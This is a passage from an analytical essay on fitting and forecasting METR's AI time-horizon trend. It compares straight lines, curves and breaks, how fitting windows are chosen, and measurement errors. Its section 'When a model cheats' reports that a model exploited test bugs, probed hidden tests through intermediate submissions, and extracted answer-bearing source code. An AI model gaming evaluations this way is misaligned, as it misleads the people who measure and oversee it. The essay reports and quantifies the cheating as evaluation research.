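Real models aren't released at even intervals, so the 16-model refit on METR's original suite is a fairer test. A quadratic fitted to those models has a doubling time that shrinks smoothly from about 360 days at GPT-2 to 141 days at Claude Opus 4.5. The last column below shows straight-line fits to the same release dates, with every horizon moved onto that curve.

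| Models released | Doubling time, measured horizons | Doubling time, horizons on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 166 days | 159 days |
| since 2024 | 131 days | 151 days |
| in 2025 | 147 days | 145 days |

The curve reproduces most of the pattern without a break. The largest mismatch, in the since-2024 window, is only a little over one standard error if models scatter by half a doubling.

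How well do the three descriptions fit the measured horizons? The sum of squared errors, in squared doublings, is 4.9 for the line, 2.2 for the curve and 2.1 for the best break. More parameters always reduce this error, so a fair comparison needs a penalty, such as the one in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n

Here n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared errors, and k is the number of parameters. A lower BIC is better. The BIC is 9.9 lower for the curve than for the single line, and 8.4 lower for the break. So the single line does badly compared with both, and the curve and the break are nearly tied.

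This result depends heavily on GPT-2. A straight line through the other 15 models implies a horizon of 0.9 seconds for GPT-2, and a quadratic implies 3.6 seconds. METR's estimate is about two seconds, with an interval from nearly zero to eight seconds. If the true value were half a second, the quadratic would fit barely better than the line. Kwa was right that GPT-2's exact horizon has little effect on the doubling time fitted to the whole record, but it has a large effect on whether the trend appears to curve.

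### When did the break happen?

In the refit, the best break date is 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o, and the doubling time drops from 224 days to 134. But a break in March 2022, when GPT-3.5 came out, fits nearly as well, with a squared error of 2.4. A forecaster who started the window at the earlier break would get a doubling time of about 165 days.

The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* fits a broken line to METR's frontier models and puts the break in February or March 2024. After a commenter warned that such dates are unstable, the author refit the line with random models left out. Half of the resulting dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but the earliest 5% fell before 2023. Another forum user also fit a broken line and found the break in March 2024 for 50% horizons and April 2024 for 80% horizons. On a criterion similar to BIC,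 that broken line scored better than a quadratic, and both scored better than a single straight line.

*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found a bend at about the same time in a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index puts 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 on one scale. Epoch kept the 17 models that set a new high score, tried 5,000 possible break dates, and chose the one that left the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before the break and 15.5 after it. The same method gave a smaller speed-up of 40% for METR's horizons, in October 2024.

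The April date is very uncertain. When Epoch resampled its data, the central 90% of break dates ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Starting a window in 2024 is therefore reasonable, but the data are also consistent with a break in 2023.

### Searching for the best date

Trying many dates and keeping the best one makes a break look more certain than it is. If growth never changed and a test at any one date had a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing five independent dates would give a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Epoch's 5,000 dates are far from independent, because moving the break by a day hardly changes the fit. But with 17 models, there are perhaps a dozen places where moving the break could change the fit, which is still enough to make a break look noticeably more certain than it is.

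In the 16-model refit, an ordinary test for a bend at the best-fitting date gives a p-value of about 0.001. Multiplying by a dozen to correct for the search over dates raises it to about 0.01. The quadratic fit involves no search, and its p-value is about 0.002. Both tests assume independent errors, which favors finding a bend.

The BIC only partly corrects for the search over break dates, because it treats the break date as one ordinary parameter. For the capabilities index, the broken line's BIC was 3.4 lower than the straight line's. Counting the date as two parameters would add ln 17, or about 2.8, to the broken line's BIC and shrink the difference to about 0.6.

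A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested starting instead from prior odds, for example 4 to 1 in favour of a single line, and updating on the data. Epoch gives a Bayes factor of 5.7 for the break, meaning the data are 5.7 times as likely with a break as without one. A sceptic who started at those odds would end up at 1.4 to 1 in favour of the break, a probability of about 59%. Much of the case for an acceleration therefore has to come from other evidence.

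### Testing curves on models they weren't fitted to

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids penalties for complexity by scoring curves on their forecasts. It covers four metrics: METR's 50% time horizons from the new suite, the capabilities index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a benchmark where models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch fitted eight curves to each:

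1. a single straight line
2. separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models
3. a straight line with or without a break, whichever had the lower BIC
4. a line whose slope grows only with the logarithm of time, y = a + t(b + c·ln t)
5. a quadratic
6. a power law, y = a + b(t + t₀)^p with p above 1
7. an exponential, y = a + b·e^(ct)
8. a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which reaches infinity at the date t₀

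Time horizons enter as logarithms, so the seventh curve means that the logarithm itself grows exponentially.

For METR's data, Epoch first fitted each curve to models up to January 2024 and measured its forecast error on later ones. It then added the next model, refitted, and repeated this until the data ran out. The main score was the error over the six months after each cut-off, a period Epoch had chosen in advance. Fitting noise doesn't improve a curve's score, because the noise in past models' results doesn't help predict the results of new ones.

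Time horizons, the capabilities index and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. On all three, separate lines for reasoning and other models fit best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast. This faster growth is evidence against the recent speed-up being only a single boost.

The results held when Epoch used major named releases instead of record-setting models, and when it converted the data to daily values so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress. But the ranking of the curves was close. Epoch left out one observation at a time (or a block of days in the daily data) and counted a curve among the best if it beat the winner in at least 5% of these runs. Several upward curves met this threshold for each metric, so Epoch says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

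Six-month forecasts are a weak test of whether the trend curves or has a break. In the 16-model refit, the curve's and the break's forecasts for six months after Opus 4.5 differ by only a sixth of a doubling, while individual models scatter around both by about 0.4 doublings. The two differ substantially only over the longer periods that forecasters care about, and nobody can score those forecasts yet.

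A single line fitted WeirdML V2 best, with no acceleration. Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such a constrained setting. The three metrics that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training can reward correct ones. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the fit might have missed a real break. The WeirdML result is a reason not to assume that progress accelerated on all kinds of work, and it is weaker evidence against an acceleration on METR's tasks.

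### Was 2023 just slow?

Epoch compares recent growth with a trend that starts in 2023 (or March 2022 for the capabilities index). The comparison therefore doesn't depend on the doubtful measurement of GPT-2, but it also provides little evidence about whether growth is faster now than in 2019–2022. If 2023 was unusually slow, growth could have sped up afterwards just by returning to normal.

The apparent break in 2024 may come from starting the record at GPT-4. On METR's original suite, the horizon rose from 0.6 minutes for GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 a year later. It doubled every 115 days, faster than in the since-2024 fit on the same suite. Growth then almost stopped until GPT-4o, after which there were two more fast years. A record that starts with GPT-4 leaves out the first fast year, so the later speedup looks like a break. This is the best argument for giving the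 whole record some weight even after Epoch's results, but it isn't a strong one, because METR's measurement of GPT-3.5 is makeshift.

The capabilities index shows the same lull. Epoch AI published newer scores in September 2026, with trend lines that rise 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for other models. The slower trend averages two different years. The top score among models without reasoning rose only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then another 11 points by GPT-4.5 a year later.

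Progress in models without reasoning therefore sped up too, to nearly the pace of reasoning models. This matches the early gains of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on METR's tasks. Epoch says its split is imperfect because developers also increased their use of reinforcement learning and used more compute to run models at around the same time.

The newer scores are some evidence for a break in the trend rather than a steady curve. The frontier rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the increase from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year had been part of a steady quadratic, the frontier should have risen about 3 points a year faster in the later period than in the earlier one. Errors of a point or two in the scores at either end could hide much of that difference, so the evidence against a curve is modest.

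Equal steps on the index also may not be equal gains in ability. *General capability*, a forum post about measuring AI, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 needn't mean the same improvement as going from 85 to 100. Stretching the upper part of such a scale could turn a straight line into a curve. But the index corresponds fairly well to time horizons. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that a linear fit from index scores to the logarithm of METR's time horizons had an R² of 0.85.

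### Four shapes, one set of data

The post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits a statistical model to results on individual tasks, instead of fitting a curve to one horizon per AI. The model estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty together. Difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, but also varies at random between tasks of the same length. Ability follows one of four shapes over time: linear, quadratic, a power law, or a curve that levels off.

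All four predicted successes and failures about equally well when the author tested them on data held out from the fit. The forecasts were another matter:

| Shape of ability over time | One-month date | 95% interval | 125-year date |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 |
| power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 |
| quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 |

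The curve that levels off almost never reaches a one-month time horizon. It fits past data as well as the other curves do, so the data can't rule out a plateau or establish superexponential growth.

The choice between the linear and quadratic versions moves the one-month date by ten months and the 125-year date by 31 months. These dates should not be compared directly with dates from METR's own fits. The linear version has a doubling time of 4.3 months. At that rate, Opus 4.5's measured horizon would reach 167 hours in September 2027, a year earlier than the date in the table. If the post counts a month as about 730 calendar hours, that would explain nine months of the difference. The intervals are also too narrow, as the author says, because the model treats the human times as exact.

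The main analysis uses only models that METR ran on the new suite, so it can't directly test for a break in early 2024. Kwa commented that METR has data back to 2019. He guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward power law would fit the whole range best, and said the other shapes probably wouldn't fit the earlier trend well. The author then added the older models. The four shapes still fitted about equally well, but the data now had a visible kink that was hard to fit with any single smooth trend.

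The author didn't fit a line with a break, because the computation takes too long, but a reader later did. The fit put the break in early 2024. Stacking, which weights statistical models by how well they predict, gave the broken line 64% of the weight. The reader called this a lean, since a straight line fitted almost as well. The data from older AI models therefore give some support for a break over a smooth curve, but again the evidence is not conclusive.

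### The argument over superexponential growth

If the measurements can't identify the shape of the trend, forecasters have to argue about it on other grounds. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton, who works at the AI alignment theory group ARC, objects to giving a superexponential fit to METR's horizons more than about 5% weight. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that they mostly agreed about the data, which they thought did little to separate exponential from superexponential growth. But the group gives superexponential growth much more weight for conceptual reasons.

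One of these reasons is that people have general skills for managing long projects, such as planning and correcting course. An AI model that learned them could move from one-year to two-year projects more easily than from one-day to two-day projects. Hilton doesn't believe that these skills let people do projects of any length. He expects the output an AI can produce per unit of feedback to grow in proportion to training inputs, meaning compute and the efficiency of training. Those inputs have grown exponentially, so horizons should too, unless AI starts to speed up AI research. He admits that it is speculative to assume the length of a task for an AI tracks its length for a human.

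The other reason is the argument from an infinite horizon, which Kwa also finds good. Hilton replies that an infinite horizon requires perfect reliability. A system that succeeds on 99% of million-year tasks would finish ten in a row only 90% of the time, and longer series even less often. The AI Futures forecaster called this the main argument against an infinite horizon, but found it hard to believe that an AI near the limits of intelligence would almost always fail at tasks of some length. They remained unsure, and thought the answer might depend on whether the definition includes a limit on cost or time.

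Part of this dispute is about METR's fixed 50% success threshold, since people also fail more often on long tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong post, compares AI success rates with human ones instead, and argues that METR's measure probably understates progress towards human level. This kind of horizon can become infinite as soon as AI models match people on long tasks. It might curve upward while METR's 50% horizon stays on a straight line, so evidence about one trend isn't evidence about the other.

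Hilton has since found a possible counterexample to his view in mathematics. He quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown, who described models moving from five-second problems to one-minute, ten-minute and 100-minute ones in successive years. Brown expected that, with problem length growing tenfold a year, AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem in perhaps 2028, but he says it happened much sooner. Hilton says this jump would be substantial evidence against his argument if careful measurement confirms it.

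For now it is weak evidence, because a famous solved problem is a selected success, while a time horizon also counts the problems of similar length that AI failed to solve. One commenter noted that mathematics scores on the capabilities index don't obviously curve upward, apart from a possible jump with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hilton answered that they needn't curve upward, because a problem that takes people a very long time may not be equally long for an AI.

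### From a bend to a forecast

For the one-month threshold, the choice between a break and a curve may matter less than these arguments suggest. In the 16-model refit, both reach it in November 2027, while the single line reaches it in February 2029. The match is partly luck, because the curve is still slightly flatter than the broken line when Opus 4.5 comes out and overtakes it only later. The curve reaches a horizon of 125 working years ten months before the broken line does. Someone forecasting month-long tasks can therefore focus mostly on how far to trust the single line.

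The evidence suggests that line does not describe the past well. Growth has been faster since early 2024 than in the year before, both on several measures and when the curves are used to forecast models they were not fitted to. It is probably also faster than the average since 2019, but that conclusion depends more on GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and the slow year after GPT-4.

None of this determines the future slope. The broken line keeps its new slope forever only because its formula allows just one break, and a quadratic keeps steepening also because of its formula. If the slope changed once because developers changed how they train models, it can change again in either direction. A forecaster can be nearly certain that growth sped up in 2024 and still give substantial weight to a return to the older rate.

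## How past forecasts fared and how reliable the measurements are

METR published its three January 2026 fits a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, so that model is a fair first test of them. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes. Over 73 days, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(73/196.5) = 1.29 at the whole-record rate and 2^(73/88.6) = 1.77 at the since-2024 rate, which gives forecasts of 414 and 566 minutes for Opus 4.6. METR measured 719 minutes (11 hours 59 minutes).

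The recent fit came closer, but this was a weak test because the two forecasts are less than half a doubling apart and METR's interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, includes both. The starting value is also uncertain. Using the low and high ends of Opus 4.5's interval gives 220 to 943 minutes for the whole-record forecast and 301 to 1,290 minutes for the recent one. Lee reports that David Rein of METR stressed on Twitter that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

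METR also changed its method between the two measurements. The 320-minute figure for Opus 4.5 predates its March 2026 correction, while the 719-minute figure for Opus 4.6 includes it. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by a full 20%, the forecasts would drop to 331 and 453 minutes, and Opus 4.6 would beat both by more. Other reasonable choices narrow the gap. Leaving out the public tasks gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 431 minutes, close to the whole-record forecast. Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's post on modelling assumptions, also tried to remove the effect of noise in the task lengths, which gave 458 minutes. Both adjustments together give 320 minutes, the same as the measured value for Opus 4.5. The same adjustments would probably lower Opus 4.5 as well, so the match doesn't mean there was no progress. But a forecaster could use Opus 4.6 to support either window, depending on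 which adjustments they accept.

### Nine months after the fits

The ratio between the two windows' forecasts doubles every 161 days, so later models give a better test. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview about two months after Opus 4.6. For that date, the whole-record rate gives 8.6 hours and the since-2024 rate gives 15 hours. METR's estimate was "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so the whole-record forecast falls just inside the interval.

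In November 2026, METR updated its chart with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Astra came out in early September, 283 days after Opus 4.5. The table shows what several earlier fits imply for that date.

| Basis of the forecast | Doubling time | Horizon in early September 2026 |
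|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 paper, whole-record line | 207 days | 5 hours |
| since 2019, starting from Opus 4.5 | 196.5 days | 14 hours |
| since 2023, starting from Opus 4.5 | 130.8 days | 24 hours |
| since 2024, starting from Opus 4.5 | 88.6 days | 49 hours |
| Akimov's last six months, starting from Opus 4.6 | 45.5 days | 290 hours |

If a work week is 40 hours, the since-2024 forecast was about 20% too high and the since-2019 forecast was too low by a factor of almost three. Thomas Kwa wrote in a note for METR that the error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. Applied to 40 hours, that gives a range of 20 to 80 hours, which includes the since-2023 and since-2024 forecasts but not the other three. Akimov's six-month window produced a forecast that was much too high.

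I put limited trust in the exact ranking, because "about a work week" is a round figure that Faisal got second-hand. It also comes from different tasks than Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. Taken at face value, the two numbers imply a doubling time of 97 days. If the new tasks give horizons twice as long as the old ones would for the same model, the doubling time is 148 days, which is slower than the since-2023 fit. Faisal also gives METR's updated doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

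Someone who prefers the long window can reply that fast growth hasn't ended yet. Their argument was about average growth over two or three years, so nine months of data can't refute it. The more specific forecast in *METR Time Horizons*, that growth would slow during 2026, now has less support. Still, a line fitted over several years would hardly change if a slowdown had begun in the summer.

### Forecasts that stayed close to the long trend

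Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* gives the numbers of the METR employee who soon thought her software forecasts were too conservative. On 14 January 2026, she forecast the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she wasn't sure whether growth had become faster than that trend, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

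Her forecast put a low probability on the recent trend continuing. Starting from Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, her median of 24 hours corresponds to a doubling time of 174 days, and 40 hours corresponds to 132 days. A four-month doubling time would give 47 hours, above her 80th percentile. She mentioned that the trend might be faster, but this possibility moved her median by only a quarter of a doubling.

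METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February, five weeks after the forecast, with a horizon of 12 hours. That was still below her year-end median, but ten months of the year remained. She also looked at the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She now guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

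The revised guess may turn out too high. By November, Astra's reported time horizon of 40 hours had reached her old 80th percentile. At 110 days per doubling, a 40-hour horizon in early September would grow to about 85 hours by the end of December. A forecaster who has just guessed too low can easily overcorrect, especially when the newest measurement is also the noisiest.

Other forecasts that used a compromise growth rate were also low. Ryan Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time, applied to GPT-5's 214 minutes, gives about 18 hours for early September 2026. The AI Futures Project's median doubling time of 5.5 months, from December 2025, gives about 17 hours when it starts from Opus 4.5. METR's high-end projection for OpenAI's models was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was already above that in the spring, though that model is Anthropic's, so it doesn't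 strictly count against the projection.

All the forecasters had the same measurements and the same slow early trend, and their forecasts were too cautious compared with the same few models. These misses are therefore not independent evidence, but they do show that a compromise between fitting windows can still predict growth that is too slow.

### Very few tasks near the frontier

Each new horizon estimate depends mainly on tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and METR has never had many such tasks for its best models. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, points out that frontier models' horizons were between one and four hours in 2025, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks.

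In the post's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks of two to four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests. According to the post, Anthropic may have avoided training on such tasks for safety reasons. If so, a company's policy on one subject lowered its model's measured ability across all software work.

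A commenter there listed the raw success rates behind the horizons: 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. The five-point rise from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 doubled the horizon. If all 170 tasks counted equally, that rise would amount to eight or nine more tasks solved.

The post also claims that METR's logistic formula makes the exponential trend almost automatic. A METR employee replied that other curves produce the same trend, including a crude straight line through each model's success rates. The employee argued that horizons grow exponentially because raw scores rise steadily and METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of the time humans take to complete them. I think this reply successfully defends the exponential trend. It also means that the slope over a short period depends on which tasks METR had at the lengths horizons reached in that period.

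Time Horizon 1.1 added long tasks, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already calls the suite "nearly saturated". Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Running a model repeatedly on the same task adds little information after the first attempt. Drew Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

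### When a model cheats

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

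METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated count as failures to over 270 hours if they count as successes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The difference is more than four and a half doublings, nearly the entire distance from Opus 4.5 to the one-month threshold. METR doesn't consider any of the values reliable.

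The whole-record rate gives 11.3 hours for late June, which happens to match the measurement under the strictest scoring rule. The since-2024 rate gives 28 hours. Under the loosest rule, both rates would look far too slow.

METR publishes a time horizon only when it is confident in the estimate. By August 2026, its chart still lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Limited staff time explains some of these gaps. But if strong models are harder to measure, they are also more likely to be missing, which would distort fits to recent models the most. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used five other tasks, including a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a limited budget and a dataset for judging conceptual arguments.

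### The correction of March 2026

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on β, the steepness of a model's success curve. METR had set the penalty too high, which made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, most tasks are shorter than its horizon, so a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, and the effect reverses. The mistake therefore raised the newest horizons and lowered the oldest, which made the trend too steep. Correcting it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, or a third of a doubling.

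METR's post describes a related weakness that the correction didn't remove. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was strictly better. A few failures on easy tasks make the logistic curve shallow, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain its far end. Without those failures, the curve can fall more steeply. Barry also tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. The version that best predicted results on unseen tasks gave all models the same steepness.

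Noise in the human times biases horizons in the same direction. Barry estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are therefore probably shorter than their listed times. To estimate the effect, he added more noise, recorded how horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40% but had little effect on models before Opus 4.5. He warns against relying on those numbers and thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty.

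### Which errors change the slope

Suppose the measured horizon of model i is too high by eᵢ doublings. The fitted slope is then too high by

Δb = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)·eᵢ / Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²

If all models have the same error, the deviations from the average date cancel out and Δb is zero.

An error e in the newest model's measurement alone doesn't cancel. It changes the fitted slope by e·(dₙ − d̄)/Σ(dᵢ − d̄)². In a short window the denominator shrinks much faster than the numerator, so the same error changes the slope more. The table shows two examples on the 16-model refit. In the first, Opus 4.5's true horizon is half the measured one. In the second, the true horizons of the three newest models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5) are 20% lower than measured.

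| Models released | Doubling time as measured | Opus 4.5 halved | Three newest 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 199 days | 199 days |
| since 2023 | 166 days | 175 days | 174 days |
| since 2024 | 131 days | 143 days | 141 days |
| in 2025 | 147 days | about 210 days | about 183 days |

Halving one model's horizon makes the 2025-only trend slower than the whole-record trend. The since-2024 fit is much less sensitive, and its 12-day change isn't enough to bring it near 196 days. So errors of this size can explain part of the difference between the windows, but not most of it.

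Many errors fall between these two cases, because models with similar horizons share them. If the suite's tasks of one to four hours were unusually easy for AI, the measured horizons of all the 2025 models would be too long, but GPT-4's wouldn't be affected. Unlike an error common to all models, this would change the slope. Growth would look faster while models were entering that range, then slower once they had passed it.

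### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data is one such range. Their refit puts a flexible curve f into METR's logistic formula:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

Here α is an AI model's ability, and f is a curve, the same for all models, that converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method amounts to assuming that f is straight. Letting f bend improved predictions for unseen task families on all 12 of the researchers' scoring measures, and the gain was largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

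Within the flat stretch, a small gain in ability can add almost four doublings to the true horizon. Nguyen and Fithian don't work out the effect on fitting windows, but counting doublings gives a rough estimate. From GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about 13 times, and 30% of those doublings were in the flat stretch. The share is 48% for a window that starts with GPT-4 in 2023, 43% for one that starts with GPT-4o in 2024, and zero for 2025 alone. Doublings that take so little gain in ability would therefore steepen the since-2023 and since-2024 fits most.

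They can't account for all of the fast growth, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the flat stretch, with a horizon of 60 minutes. Between that model and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 113 days.

Another of the researchers' results suggests METR's published horizons contain little of this distortion. Their estimates of ability α, once rescaled to fit METR's chart, matched it almost perfectly (R² of 0.996), and more closely than their own estimates of time horizons did. This is probably because METR fits each curve to tasks of all lengths and doesn't let it bend, which smooths out the sudden jump between 2 and 30 minutes. If so, METR's chart shows something close to ability, measured in hours. A doubling on the chart in 2024 would then have taken about as much improvement as a doubling in any other year, and the flat stretch would not be a good reason to distrust the fit to data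 since 2024.

A better reason to distrust any extrapolation to one month is that the relation between task length and difficulty may change. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should stay roughly straight for longer tasks. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones, models will reach a one-month horizon soon after they reach a one-week horizon. If they are much more difficult, horizons could stall even while ability keeps rising at the same pace. Neither a long fitting window nor a short one contains any information about how much more difficult month-long tasks are.

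### Are month-long tasks really longer?

Planned Obsolescence gives a reason to expect another flat stretch. Several people can't usefully split up the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the last, but a month-long project is easier to divide. If most large software projects consist of tasks that take a few weeks or less, AI models that reliably finish 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on much larger projects, with some models managing the others.

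The post's author doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. Her colleague Tom Cunningham suggests measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team, rather than one person, would need. If he is right, the usual horizon should have started to grow superexponentially in early 2026, as tasks became long enough to divide. The 3.6-month doubling time METR reported in November is no shorter than its January figure for the period since 2024, which is mild evidence against such growth.

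Long projects also contain more decisions that a computer can't grade. METR's November update included some work of this kind, according to Newsroom America. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There has been some progress at designing evaluations, where METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. OpenAI reported the same week that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

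## How to choose the weights

Fit statistics can't show which fitting window should get more weight, because they measure how well each line fits the models in its own window, and each window contains different models.

In the 16-model refit on METR's original suite, the line fitted to the whole record has an R² of 0.98 and the line fitted to the 2025 models has an R² of just under 0.9, even though the 2025 models scatter only half as far around their line. A high R² is almost automatic for the whole record because it covers 13 doublings of the time horizon, while the 2025 models cover little more than two.

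A different problem with BIC is that its ranking of two windows can depend on the unit used to measure horizons. With horizons measured in doublings, the 2025 window has the better BIC by only a few points. With the same horizons measured in factors of ten, the whole record is better by nearly 20 points, although the lines and their forecasts haven't changed. The new unit lowers BIC by 2.4 points per AI model, and the whole record has nine more models than the 2025 window. This shift would cancel out between two curves fitted to the same data. Likelihoods depend on the unit in the same way.

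Weighting windows by R² or BIC can fail badly when one window contains only the two newest models. The line passes through both points exactly, so its R² is 1 and its BIC is minus infinity, and no other window can score better.

Djogbenou (2026) points out in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* that, even on the same data, a close fit to the past doesn't ensure good forecasts. He instead chooses windows by their estimated forecast error.

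### Testing every window on the same models

One way to make windows comparable is to test them all on the same later models. The economists Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, describe a procedure that would work like this for time horizons:

1. Set aside the newest models, for example the last four.
2. In each window, fit a line to the models released before those four, and forecast the horizon of the first one.
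3. Add that model to the fit, forecast the next one, and continue to the end.
4. Average the squared forecast errors for each window.

The forecaster can then choose the window with the smallest average error, or weight each window by the inverse of its error. Epoch used a similar test to compare curves, but not windows.

This kind of cross-validation is difficult with so few models. Pesaran and Timmermann recommend at least two or three observations per estimated parameter, which means four to six models for a line. They hold back a quarter of the data for testing, which would be four of the 16 models in the refit. That leaves three models in the 2025 window, below the recommended minimum, so the window can't be tested at all. *On predictability of ultra short AR(1) sequences* (2016) rejects such cross-validation for ultra-short economic series because it needs considerably more observations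 than they have.

The test also scores forecasts only a few months ahead, to the next model, which is too short for a forecaster who cares about the next two years. In the refit, the since-2024 window had only four models by the end of 2024, so nobody could score a two-year forecast from it before the end of 2026.

*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) compares windows on the same data in another way. It checks how much worse a long window's fit does on the most recent observations than a fit to those observations alone, using a bootstrap to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. It then selects the longest window that passes this check against every shorter one.

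Li and her co-authors designed the method for financial series, where regulators expect at least 250 observations. With only a dozen models, chance can produce large differences, so the method tends to keep a long window. A forecaster who uses it on time horizons therefore favours the long window from the start, by an unstated amount.

### Turning a window into a break date

The other way to make windows comparable is to fit a broken line to all the models every time, with the slope changing on a date τ. "Since 2024" then becomes the claim that the trend last changed at the start of 2024, and "since 2019" the claim that it never changed. Each version has to explain the same 16 horizons, so their likelihoods are comparable. Bayes' rule turns them into weights:

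P(τ | y) ∝ P(τ)·p(y | τ)

P(τ) is the probability the forecaster gave to a break on date τ before seeing the data. The other factor, p(y | τ), is the probability of the measured horizons given a break on that date, averaged over the slopes the forecaster considers plausible. This averaging penalises a model with a break for its extra flexibility.

In the refit, the squared error is 2.1 for a break in May 2024 and 2.4 for one in March 2022. Both versions have the same number of parameters, so the data favour the later date by roughly

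(2.4/2.1)^(16/2) ≈ 3 to 1.

If the forecaster considered only these two dates and thought them equally likely, May 2024 would get a weight of about 75% and March 2022 about 25%. The slopes after these breaks are close to those of the since-2024 and since-2023 fits, so those windows would get roughly the same weights.

The weight on no break depends much more on the assumptions. If the forecaster starts with 50% on no break and spreads the rest evenly over a dozen possible break dates, a rough calculation from the BIC reduces the probability of no break to about 3%. But this assumes independent errors and relies heavily on GPT-2. Epoch's Bayes factor for its capabilities index gives a 15% probability of no break if the prior odds are even, and a higher one if the forecaster starts out doubting that there was a break.

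*Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews why a single estimated break date is unreliable. When a break is small, the usual confidence intervals contain the true date less often than they should, and a method with more accurate coverage can produce intervals as long as the whole sample. Spreading weight over several dates allows for this uncertainty.

A forecaster who suspects a second break, for example when AI began to speed up research at Anthropic, has to search for both dates together. With many kinds of data, a researcher can find the largest break first and then look for the next one, but according to their review, this method fails for changes in the slope of a linear trend.

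### What economists found about old data

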